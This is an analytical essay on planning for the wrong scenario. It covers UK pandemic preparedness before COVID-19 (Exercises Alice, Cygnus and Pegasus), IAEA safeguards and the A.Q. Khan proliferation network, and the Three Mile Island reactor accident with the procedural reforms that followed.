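In February 2016, health officials in London held Exercise Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak in England. It began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases. The participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before. They debated whether to quarantine people by law or ask them to isolate themselves, and whether to house them in hotels. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to test for MERS on a larger scale, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

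The health department never assigned these actions to anybody. Its most senior official, Christopher Wormald, told Hallett that staff had partly completed some of them. They did not write the paper on South Korea or plan for quarantine, and the department paused a separate project on East Asian quarantine methods to save staff time. Councils might have planned differently if they had known about Alice, but the Local Government Association, which represents them, first heard of it in 2022.

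Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much bigger. It lasted three days and involved more than 950 people from 13 government departments, the health services, local emergency planning groups and prisons. The scenario was an influenza pandemic in its seventh week, with 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise started there, so participants had no chance to practise stopping the virus early. The report on the exercise concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, social care and the services that handle dead bodies could not expand enough.

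Theresa May, then prime minister, and other ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017. They agreed that the government should consider keeping non-essential workers at home to slow transmission, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to control the spread. These were much of what Britain lacked when COVID-19 arrived three years later. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the work after the meeting, but Hallett found that its work plan omitted all three items.

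The board finished a draft law on emergency powers and some of the planning for large numbers of deaths. But it did not meet for a year from November 2018, while the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The committee of ministers that had created the board never met again after February 2017. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 detailed lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. Hallett thought the programme would have missed its deadlines even without Yellowhammer, since it was already a year late in April 2018. Some ministers credited Yellowhammer with helping in 2020, because it had left the government with about 15,000 extra staff and bigger stocks of critical medicines.

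One of the two exercises dealt with a coronavirus and the other with an influenza pandemic, but no British exercise before 2020 simulated a pandemic caused by anything other than influenza. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had compared the two exercises and asked how Britain might slow a pandemic of a new disease. They could have started with a 2005 report in which the Health Protection Agency concluded that countries with large SARS outbreaks had controlled them through tracing, quarantine and isolation at home, without a vaccine, an effective treatment or a rapid test. The agency also warned that Britain would need far more staff to do the same.

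### The officials' defence

A coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable, contrary to the departments that called COVID-19 a "black swan". Two other coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had appeared in 2002 and 2012. By 2018 WHO's list of diseases that most urgently needed research included both, along with "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown infection that might cause the next pandemic. The pandemic of 1889 to 1894, which killed about 132,000 people in the UK, may also have been caused by a coronavirus rather than influenza. Jimmy Whitworth, one of the inquiry's expert witnesses, said that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020.

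These warnings were also fairly specific, and some reached people with the power to act, since the health department had commissioned Alice. However, Whitworth and a colleague said that nobody could reasonably expect Britain to have been fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown virus, and Hallett accepted this. Planners could have foreseen the type of event, but not the details that made COVID-19 so hard to control.

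Others defended the focus on influenza, which experts across the Western world had considered the greatest large-scale threat to health. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, still held that view when he gave evidence in 2023, and Hallett did not dispute it. Influenza deserved the most attention because it has caused at least four pandemics since 1918, but that doesn't justify leaving every other pandemic off the list of threats.

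Katharine Hammond had some reason to argue that her unit lacked the capacity for several pandemic scenarios. Since 2009, at least 32 emergencies had forced the Cabinet Office to set other work aside. The government did not finish the work that followed from one scenario, and more scenarios with the same staff might only have produced more unfinished plans. But an extra scenario doesn't require a complete extra plan. Officials could have kept the influenza scenario, removed the antiviral drugs and the early vaccine, and spent a few days asking what was left. The Royal Academy of Engineering later advised using several scenarios for much the same purpose, to explore uncertainty and find out what else planners would need. Whitty and several other scientists told Hallett that they agreed.

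### Whether the disease was the main mistake

Hancock made a more serious objection, telling Hallett that planning for the wrong disease had mattered much less than the "flawed doctrine" of dealing with a disaster instead of preventing it. If so, Britain would also have failed in a severe influenza pandemic. Hancock had an obvious interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, and had been in charge of the strategy for 18 months. But Jeremy Hunt, his predecessor, agreed with him. Whitty only "half" agreed, because he thought the country also needed a practical plan for when everything else fails.

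Cygnus is good evidence for Hancock's view. It simulated a pandemic of the disease that Britain had prepared for, and the country still could not have coped. Hospitals were already close to full every winter, which would have led to more deaths in any severe pandemic. The disease still made some difference, because Britain would have had antiviral drugs against influenza from the start and could have expected a vaccine in about six months. It had no proven drug for COVID-19 when the virus arrived, and vaccination began only in December 2020.

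The two mistakes were also connected, because planning for influenza probably helped to produce the doctrine of accepting the virus's spread, or at least protected it from challenge. Accepting spread makes more sense for influenza than for most diseases. People usually pass influenza on within about three days, which leaves contact tracers little time, and the prospect of drugs and a vaccine makes the first wave look survivable. When the same officials imagined something like SARS, they assumed that tracing would work. Anyone planning for a coronavirus pandemic would have had no drugs or vaccine to rely on, and would have had to consider stopping the spread.

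A focus on influenza did not have to keep planners from trying to slow a pandemic. The United States also built its plans around influenza, but those plans included measures to slow the disease. In 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised that in the most severe kind of influenza pandemic, communities should close schools for up to 12 weeks, cancel large gatherings and ask the families of sick people to stay at home. The country still fared badly against COVID-19. Many of the first test kits that the CDC sent out in 2020 did not work, the country had no quick way to test on a large scale, and more than a million Americans eventually died. A plan to slow influenza by closing schools doesn't depend much on knowing who is infected, so it gave planners little reason to build up testing.

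South Korea had already dealt with a coronavirus outbreak before COVID-19. In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS back from the Middle East, and it spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. Afterwards, Hallett reports, the country added isolation beds and organised public and private laboratories into a network that could expand testing rapidly. When COVID-19 arrived in January 2020, South Korea quickly found infected people and isolated them. By the end of that year it had recorded about 900 deaths in a population of 52 million, while the UK had recorded more than 70,000 among 67 million people.

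The gap narrowed later. By mid-2023 South Korea had counted about 35,000 deaths, which put its death rate at roughly a fifth of Britain's. Most of those deaths came in 2022, after the great majority of adults had been vaccinated, so holding the virus back until there was a vaccine still looks like a large benefit. It is unclear how much of that benefit came from the preparations after MERS, because South Koreans were also more willing to wear masks and the government could use phone and card records to trace contacts. Like Britain, South Korea had prepared for its last outbreak, and it was lucky that the next one was similar. The same laboratories and contact tracers might have achieved less against a fast-spreading influenza.

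Planning for the wrong scenario therefore explains some of Britain's failures much better than others. It explains well why Britain lacked large-scale testing and tracing, and why planners didn't consider quarantine or lockdown. It doesn't explain why officials failed to finish acting on so many lessons about influenza itself, or why they never assigned the actions from a coronavirus exercise. Those failures had more to do with staffing, Brexit and poor management, although officials also had little reason to hurry when a risk assessment put the likely toll of a new coronavirus at 200 deaths.

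### The new strategy and Exercise Pegasus

The UK government has since widened its planning. The 2022 edition of the classified risk assessment included more generic pandemic scenarios, which Hallett welcomed as a work in progress. In March 2026 the *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) replaced the 2011 influenza strategy, which officials had meant to "refresh" since 2018.

Planning under the new strategy starts with how a disease spreads. The UK government (2026) has promised response plans for all five main routes of transmission, including air, food and water, and insects. It has also promised testing and contact tracing that can expand quickly, and better evidence on measures such as social distancing. It says that about £1 billion of health protection funding backs the strategy over the current spending period. Much of this work is still to come, and many of the commitments run to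 2030. Officials have drafted a plan for respiratory diseases and were due to start adapting it to the other four routes in 2026. The strategy is explicitly not a pandemic response plan, so its value will depend on what departments build.

The government tested some of its new arrangements in Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025, which it calls the largest pandemic exercise in British history. According to a ministerial statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), the exercise took place on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October and covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a pandemic. The scenario used a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. This was a good choice because participants could not simply repeat the response to influenza or COVID-19. The exercise also included the containment stage,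 which Cygnus had skipped.

Few results are public so far. The UK government has said that Pegasus showed a need for clearer decision-making roles and guidance, particularly for local organisations. A minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that a last phase, on recovery, would take place that summer and a full report would follow in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Hallett had recommended that governments publish their findings within three months of completing an exercise. Under this timetable, councils and hospitals will wait more than a year after the containment phase for the full report.

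## Wrong actor: nuclear safeguards and the A.Q. Khan network

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards, a system of accounting and inspections, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Unlike a pandemic plan, which starts from a hazard, safeguards start from an actor, namely a government that declares its uranium and plutonium to the agency and then secretly takes some of it for a bomb. In October 2003, American and Italian officials removed five containers from a cargo ship, the BBC China, and exposed a different kind of actor, a loose group of businessmen who, with the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, had been selling other countries the equipment to make their own bomb material. The agency's accounts covered almost nothing they sold.

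### Counting uranium and plutonium

Most countries accept safeguards because they belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The standard safeguards agreement, known by its document number INFCIRC/153, follows the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). It aims for the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and relies mainly on accountancy, supported by seals and cameras.

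The agency had to turn "timely" and "significant" into numbers. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. How soon inspectors need to notice a loss depends on how long a government with everything else ready would take to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, and the detection goals come from the 2001 edition. The agency could relax those goals for countries where it was satisfied that nothing was hidden.

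| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | as above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

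To look for missing material, inspectors check what amounts to a stocktake:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

*MUF* is the material unaccounted for, *PB* is the stock at the start of the period, *X* is what came in, *Y* is what went out, and *PE* is the stock the operator measures at the end.

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg. It should have 110 kg left, but the year-end count finds 107 kg. The missing 3 kg could be measurement error rather than theft, because nobody can measure powder and scrap perfectly. The agency expects an error of about 0.5% at this type of plant, which on 400 kg gives a standard deviation of 2 kg. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of years when no plutonium is taken, they will investigate only when more than about 3.3 kg is missing, so they would not investigate the 3 kg. A loss of 8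 kg, one significant quantity, would trigger an investigation about 99 times in 100.

The method is weaker at very large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel, with an expected error of 1%, the standard deviation is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there have to rely more on frequent checks, cameras and seals. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

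Now suppose an engineer at the fuel plant sells a foreign buyer the drawings for a centrifuge and a container of aluminium parts. A centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. No uranium or plutonium has moved, so all four numbers in the balance stay the same, and the inspectors will correctly report that nothing is missing. They might find out later, when the buyer feeds uranium into the machines, but only if they know where to look.

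Governments had wanted a narrow system. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must avoid hampering a country's economic development. The agreement covers all uranium and plutonium in a country's peaceful activities, whether or not the government has declared it. But according to NTI (2021), a non-proliferation group, inspectors could in practice visit only certain areas of declared facilities.

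### From buying to selling

Khan worked with centrifuge designs in the Netherlands in the early 1970s and took them home to Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. Pakistan could not openly buy an enrichment plant, so Khan bought the equipment piece by piece. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) counts at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen who did business with him. His agents paid up to 50% above the market price and named false customers on order forms. When governments restricted complete machines, the agents ordered components or unfinished parts instead. Some of this was legal, and a British engineer who supplied Khan for 25 years boasted that his shipments had always complied with the export rules at the time.

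Khan later used the same contacts to sell nuclear technology. According to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), Iran received centrifuge drawings and samples in the late 1980s, and North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. The network also offered Iraq enrichment technology and a bomb design in 1990. Most of the equipment in these early deals was second-hand from Pakistan's programme, and some of the network's goods were so poor that Khan had to replace them.

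Libya wanted far more than Pakistan's discarded equipment. It ordered a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which would need about a million parts, or 100 per machine. The deal also included uranium gas and a weapon design. The gas was the only part of the order that Libya, as a member of the NPT, had to report to the agency, and Libya kept it secret.

The network needed a factory to fill the order. Khan's deputy was B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman who worked through a computer company in Dubai. In 2001 Tahir offered a contract to Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a Malaysian firm, according to the Taipei Times (2008). A company spokesperson told Energy News Bulletin that SCOPE had made the parts in good faith for a Dubai customer and believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysian police cleared SCOPE and concluded that Tahir knew the parts' real purpose. Their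 finding calls for some caution because the prime minister's son had a stake in SCOPE's parent company. It is still plausible, since a workshop can cut aluminium tubes to a drawing without knowing what they are for.

OODA Loop's *Malaysian Company Tied to Nuclear Trade Network* records that SCOPE sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. Dubai suited the network because its free-trade zones had few controls and middlemen could store goods there, repackage them and send them on under a new description.

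The network is hard to classify as state or private. Khan's purchases for Pakistan had the state's money and authority behind them, and Pakistani embassies helped until at least the late 1990s. Fitzpatrick describes the Libyan sale as almost entirely private and beyond the state's control. Khan's foreign partners sometimes started deals themselves. Pakistani accounts describe Khan as a rogue operator, which is convenient for the government, but that description fits the Libyan deal better than the earlier ones.

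### The BBC China

By 2003, American and British intelligence had informants inside the network. American agents tracked a shipment from the Malaysian factory to Dubai, where workers moved the containers to a German-owned ship, according to President George W. Bush (CNN, 2004). The ship was the BBC China, bound for Tripoli. On 4 October it made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. RUSI cites an account in which officials gave the captain the numbers of the five containers they wanted, and American military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse. The containers held about 25,000 centrifuge parts, in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The cargo papers listed the contents as used machinery parts.

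The governments involved kept the seizure quiet. According to the Malaysia Police (2004) report, CIA and MI6 representatives met the head of Malaysia's Special Branch on 10 November, and an investigation in Malaysia followed. Libya had already been talking to the United States and Britain about giving up its weapons programmes. The containers gave the two governments physical proof that they could show the Libyans without revealing all their sources, and Libya publicly renounced the programmes in December. On 4 February 2004, Khan confessed on Pakistani television. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him shortly afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*.

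Tarvainen, then head of the IAEA's trade analysis unit, recalled in *Unfair Trade* (2009) that the agency had picked up weak signs of something in Libya but could not tell whether they mattered. The agency had no tools for checking on a network that crossed borders and included private sellers.

### Repairs before and after Khan

The most important reform of safeguards came six years before the seizure. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. That discovery and trouble in North Korea led the IAEA to adopt a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A government that brings the protocol into force must tell the agency where companies make sensitive equipment, report exports of specialised items, and give inspectors access to more places.

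On paper, these rules would have covered a workshop making centrifuge parts in Malaysia, but a government can report only what it knows about. Tarvainen pointed out that officials may know little about what happens in their free-trade zones, and that a government with a secret programme will leave it out of its declarations. The protocol therefore helps against a network like Khan's mainly in the customer's country, where inspectors have a better chance of finding an undeclared plant.

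The protocol is voluntary. At the end of June 2025 it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026. Once the protocol is in force, the agency must still evaluate the whole country before it concludes that all nuclear material there is in peaceful use. The EU (2026) told the agency's board in June that the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still working on 63.

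Some important countries are outside the protocol. Iran applied it provisionally from 2016 and stopped in February 2021. Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026) reports that the nuclear cooperation agreement the United States signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026 does not require it, although the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that other inspection powers being prepared for the agency came close. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Short notice makes it harder to hide a diversion at a known plant but does not help inspectors find an unknown one.

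The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) deals with goods in transit. Bush launched it in May 2003, a few months before the Taranto seizure, and in 2004 proposed expanding it to act directly against smuggling networks. Participating governments agree to stop and search suspicious cargo under their existing laws. More than 100 have endorsed the initiative, but it is not based on a treaty and creates no new right to board a foreign ship on the high seas. It also depends on somebody knowing which ship to stop, as officials did at Taranto, where they already had the container numbers.

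UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every UN member, including those outside the NPT, to outlaw the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-state actors and to control exports of related materials. Fitzpatrick notes that this was the first universal duty to have export controls, but regrets that the resolution set no common standard for them. A country can therefore pass a law, report it and hardly enforce it. Malaysia did not pass its main export control law until 2010. The committee that monitors the resolution has a mandate until 2032, but the quality of controls still varies from country to country.

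Khan's habit of buying goods just below the legal threshold called for a different remedy, the catch-all control. Ordinary export controls apply to listed items, while a catch-all control applies to any item if the exporter knows, or the government warns, that it is for a weapons programme. Several Western countries already had such rules when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, added one to its guidelines in 2004. Pakistan, North Korea and Iran are not among the group's 48 members. A catch-all control would have made it riskier for the British engineer to follow only the letter of the rules. It would have been much less effective against SCOPE if the company truly believed it was making parts for the oil industry, unless someone had warned the Malaysian government.

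The IAEA itself responded by starting to look at trade. In November 2004 it set up the unit that Tarvainen later headed, to collect everything the agency knew about procurement networks. Even a secret programme has to buy specialised goods on the open market, and a supplier who turns down a strange order may be the first person to notice the programme. By the end of 2007 the agency had asked about 20 governments to pass on details of such enquiries and of export licences they had refused. It had also proposed that its board ask all member states for such information, still on a voluntary basis, but the committee considering the idea could not agree on any recommendation.

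Mead, in *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst*, describes how analysts now compare a government's declarations with customs statistics and trade databases, checking quantities, dates, addresses and descriptions. When something doesn't match, the agency can question the government or send inspectors within the limits of its agreement. Baute and Ardhammar (2018), in *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade*, put the number of reports produced in 2017 at about 90. The agency still regularly used trade data in 2025. The method addresses the gap that Khan exploited, but it relies on honest records and willing informants. A customs database would have shown the BBC China's cargo as used machinery parts.

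### What governments knew, and why they waited

Several governments knew about Khan even though safeguards had not detected him. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had twice asked the Netherlands to leave Khan alone, in 1975 and again in the 1980s, so that it could follow him. This is one politician's recollection, decades later, but it fits what happened next. The US government cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the US needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance, and it restored aid on a large scale in 1981. From 1985, a law allowed aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents did so until 1989 and refused in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

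It is less clear when Western governments learned that Khan was selling as well as buying. Intelligence agencies watching for goods entering Pakistan may not notice goods leaving, and through the 1990s much of the worry about nuclear smuggling was about weapons and material from the former Soviet Union. According to Robin Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence, a picture of a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya, emerged in the spring of 2000, more than three years before the seizure.

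The agencies had a reasonable case for waiting. If they had seized the first suspicious box, they might have exposed their informants and caught one middleman while the rest of the network moved elsewhere. Fitzpatrick warns that removing a few people from such a network doesn't necessarily end it, and only a few of the roughly 40 people publicly linked to Khan's were in prison by 2007. But the delay also did harm. The parts on the BBC China came from the factory's fourth shipment, and the designs that Iran and North Korea had received could not be taken back. Whether the agencies waited too long depends on how much they knew in the 1990s, which is not clear from the public record.

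The wrong planning scenario explains why international inspectors could not see the network, but governments' political choices do more to explain why it lasted so long. If the IAEA had set up its trade unit in 1984 instead of 2004, the unit might have spotted Iranian or Libyan purchases sooner. But the IAEA would still have had no right to inspect Pakistan's enrichment plant, and the governments with the best information would still have had political reasons to keep it to themselves. If Western governments had instead prosecuted Khan's suppliers and put real pressure on Pakistan throughout the 1980s, then even with safeguards unchanged, Khan would probably have had far less to sell and fewer people to help him sell it.

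Private middlemen had supplied nuclear programs before Khan. Fitzpatrick counts at least a dozen countries that had tried to buy nuclear technology secretly. In 1983 a German dealer, Alfred Hempel, diverted about 15 tonnes of Norwegian heavy water, which some reactors use, to India through Switzerland and Dubai. Khan's network was the first known seller to offer nearly everything a country needed to enrich uranium, along with a bomb design.

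Khan's customers were all states. INFCIRC/153 was right to focus on governments that wanted a bomb, and wrong mainly about where those governments would get the means. An inspectorate that now concentrated on private networks could make a similar mistake in the opposite direction. RUSI points out that Iran and North Korea bought much of their equipment themselves, and that the next large seller could be the North Korean government, which has already supplied a reactor to Syria. Such a sale would probably not involve a rogue scientist, since the country's leaders would have to approve it.

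Experts also disagree about how much harm Khan did. Fitzpatrick thought Libya might have had a bomb by 2007 if it had not given up its programme. This looks too confident, because Libya had barely unpacked much of its equipment and lacked the expertise to use it. Iran is a stronger example of the harm he did. It started with Khan's drawings and samples and developed at least ten models of centrifuge, though a determined government might have managed this more slowly without him.

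Iran's uranium has since become a problem of the older kind. INFCIRC/153 was written for almost exactly this situation, in which a government holds declared material that might go into a bomb. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The standard goal is to detect diversion of such material within one month. A year after the attacks, Iran had still not told the agency how much had survived or where it was, according to Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*. Grossi said that an interim peace accord entitled inspectors to return, while an Iranian minister said there were no plans to let them in. The inspectors know what to look for and how to measure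 it, but they can't do so until Iran lets them in.

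## Wrong accident: reactor rules and Three Mile Island

In the 1970s, American reactor regulators concentrated on the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and caused a much smaller leak. The emergency pumps could easily have replaced the lost water, but a misleading gauge led the operators to turn them down, and about half the reactor's fuel melted.

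### Designing for the largest break

Early regulators had no reliable way to calculate how likely a reactor accident was. According to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), they instead asked designers to assume a number of "credible" events and show that the plant's safety features could handle each one. Engineers used their judgement to decide which events were credible. They included a loss of outside electricity, for example, but not a meteor strike. The credible events became the design-basis accidents.

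For each type of accident, regulators identified a bounding event, the most severe one they considered credible. Equipment that could survive it with some margin should also survive anything smaller. For a loss of cooling water, the bounding event was the largest pipe breaking in two and spilling water from both ends. A reactor shuts down at once in such an accident, but the radioactive material in its fuel keeps producing heat. At Three Mile Island, 1% of full power was about 28 megawatts, enough to boil away tens of tonnes of water an hour.

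Federal rules from 1974 required the emergency cooling system to keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 1,204°C after such a break. Engineers had to assume 20% more leftover heat than the standard estimate and the failure of an important piece of safety equipment. The rules also required them to analyse smaller breaks, but the calculations generally assumed that the remaining equipment would work and that nobody would turn it off.

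### The morning of 28 March

Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The steam generators could no longer carry away enough heat, so pressure in the reactor rose. Within seconds a relief valve opened to let out steam, as it was meant to, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed about 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open.

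Backup pumps had started, but no water reached the steam generators because somebody had left two valves closed. An operator found and opened them after eight minutes. Investigators concluded that this delay did little to damage the fuel, though it added to the confusion. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

About two minutes into the accident, the high-pressure emergency pumps started automatically and pushed roughly 3,800 litres of water a minute into the reactor. Less than three minutes later, the operators turned one pump off and cut the flow from the other to under 400 litres a minute.

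They did this because of the water level in the pressuriser, a tall tank connected to the reactor's cooling system. It normally holds water with a cushion of steam on top, which controls the pressure. No instrument measured the water in the reactor, so operators relied on the pressuriser, assuming that if it had plenty of water, so did the rest of the system. But the stuck valve was at the top of this tank. As steam escaped, the pressure fell until water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressuriser. The gauge reading therefore rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion a small change in temperature could cause a damaging surge in pressure.

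The main cooling pumps began to shake as steam passed through them, and the operators turned off two at 5.13 and the other two at 5.41. Until then the pumps had cooled the fuel well enough by moving a mixture of steam and water through it. With the pumps off, the steam and water separated, and by soon after 6 a.m. the top of the fuel was uncovered. At 6.22 the operators stopped the leak by closing a second valve behind the stuck one, but they did not restore the full flow of emergency water for some time. The hot metal around the fuel reacted with steam and produced hydrogen. The operators restored stable cooling only that evening.

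### Why the large break did not cover the small leak

In a large break, the pressure collapses and automatic pumps flood the reactor with water at low pressure. It happens too fast for operators to do much, and the gauges show fairly clearly what is wrong. In a small leak, as Bartel explains, the pressure stays high, so only the high-pressure pumps can inject water, and they deliver less of it. The leak may also continue for hours, during which operators have to decide what to do.

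A large break therefore drains the reactor faster, but a small leak can be more confusing and give operators longer to make mistakes. The bounding method works when accidents can be ranked on a single scale, as they roughly could be for the pumps. About 121,000 litres escaped in the 142 minutes before the operators stopped the leak, an average of 850 litres a minute, and the emergency pumps had been supplying more than four times that. The rules had covered the equipment needed for the leak but not what the operators might do.

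### Two warnings

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, was the first full attempt to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a team of about 60 people for three years. They put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They estimated that large pipe breaks would occur about once in 10,000 reactor-years and the smallest class of leak about once in 1,000. They also found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than the large break that the rules focused on.

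The study did not predict the accident. It had analysed a reactor from a different manufacturer, and it did not include a sequence in which operators misread a gauge and turned off pumps they needed. In September 1978 a review panel under the physicist Hal Lewis praised the study's methods and said that regulators were still paying too little attention to small leaks and human error. But the panel also found that the study had understated its uncertainty and that its summary was far too confident. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. The decision was fair, but it led newspapers to report, two months before the accident, that the best available warning was unreliable.

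The other warning was much more specific. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. The pressuriser level rose and the operators cut off the emergency water, as later happened at Three Mile Island. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes and isolated it. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so there was little leftover heat and no damage to the fuel. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes the event.

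Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling at Babcock & Wilcox, saw how serious this was. In a February 1978 memo, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978), he warned that operators might stop the pumps during a leak, and insisted on full flow until the pumps could make up for the reactor's heat. A colleague worried that this would overfill the pressuriser, and the question went unanswered for months. When the accident happened 13 months after the memo, the company had still not passed Dunn's advice on to the owners of Three Mile Island. Dunn had described the operators' mistake in advance, and acting on his warning would have required little more than a letter and some retraining.

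### The Kemeny Commission's diagnosis

President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission to investigate, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979, the Kemeny Commission reported that regulators and the industry had become preoccupied with large breaks and had assumed that if they could control those, they need not worry much about "less important" accidents. Large breaks happen so fast that machines must respond, and engineers had worked hard on those machines. The industry had paid far less attention to the people who must respond to slower accidents. Babcock & Wilcox's training simulator could not show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell.

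The commission concluded that without human failures, by managers and regulators as well as operators, the accident would have been a minor incident. Derivan argues in the operators' defence that they did what they had been trained to do. The earlier event supports this, since two crews at different plants responded to the same misleading gauge in the same way. But it is only a partial defence, because the Three Mile Island crew also saw high temperatures in the pipe beyond the relief valve and attributed them to a minor leak they already knew about.

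Poor execution explains some of what went wrong, including the closed backup valves and the handling of Dunn's memo. Lack of money explains much less, because a sensor showing the relief valve's true position would have been cheap. GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed eight investigations in *Three Mile Island* (1980) and found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but, given its strategy, had not considered most of them important. This fits the commission's diagnosis well, since a regulator focused on large breaks could know about these problems and still give them low priority.

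### Treating symptoms before finding the cause

The most important change was to the emergency procedures. Before Three Mile Island, these were mostly event-based. Operators had to identify the accident, find the procedure for it and follow the steps. This works well if they identify the accident correctly, but following the wrong procedure may cause harm. With symptom-based procedures, operators instead act on what they can observe to keep the fuel safe while they look for the cause.

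Suppose the operators see the following readings, which resemble those from about six minutes into the accident. Pressure is in bars, and one bar is roughly normal air pressure.

| Reading | Event-based approach | Symptom-based approach |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure is 93 bar and falling, down from a normal 150 | Suggests a leak, though too much cooling can also lower the pressure | At 93 bar, water boils at about 306°C |
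| Pressuriser level is high and rising | Does not fit the script for a leak, in which the level falls | Not a sufficient reason to stop the emergency pumps |
| Water temperature is 306°C | Looks close to normal | The water is at its boiling point |
| Action | Cut the emergency water so that the pressuriser does not fill | Run the emergency pumps at full flow, then look for a leak |

The important quantity is the gap between the water's temperature and its boiling point. At the normal pressure of 150 bar, water boils at about 342°C, so water at 306°C has a margin of 36 degrees. At 93 bar, the margin is zero. The operators at Three Mile Island had readings of both temperature and pressure, but their training did not direct them to compare the two, and no meter displayed the margin.

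Within days of the accident, the NRC told plants with the same type of reactor to keep the high-pressure pumps running for at least 20 minutes, and until the water was at least 28 degrees below boiling, unless the low-pressure pumps had taken over. It later required meters that showed this margin. In the early 1980s, reactor owners rewrote their emergency procedures. Operators at plants built by Westinghouse, another manufacturer, now check six functions in order of priority, regardless of what they believe caused the emergency. They start with whether the chain reaction has stopped and whether the fuel is being cooled.

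These procedures depend on working instruments and on engineers having chosen the right symptoms to watch. Operators also eventually need to diagnose the fault, because adding water does not close a stuck valve. Modern procedures therefore still include scripts for some specific accidents, such as a burst steam generator tube, and use symptom checks to catch a wrong diagnosis before it does much harm.

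### What planning for the large break achieved

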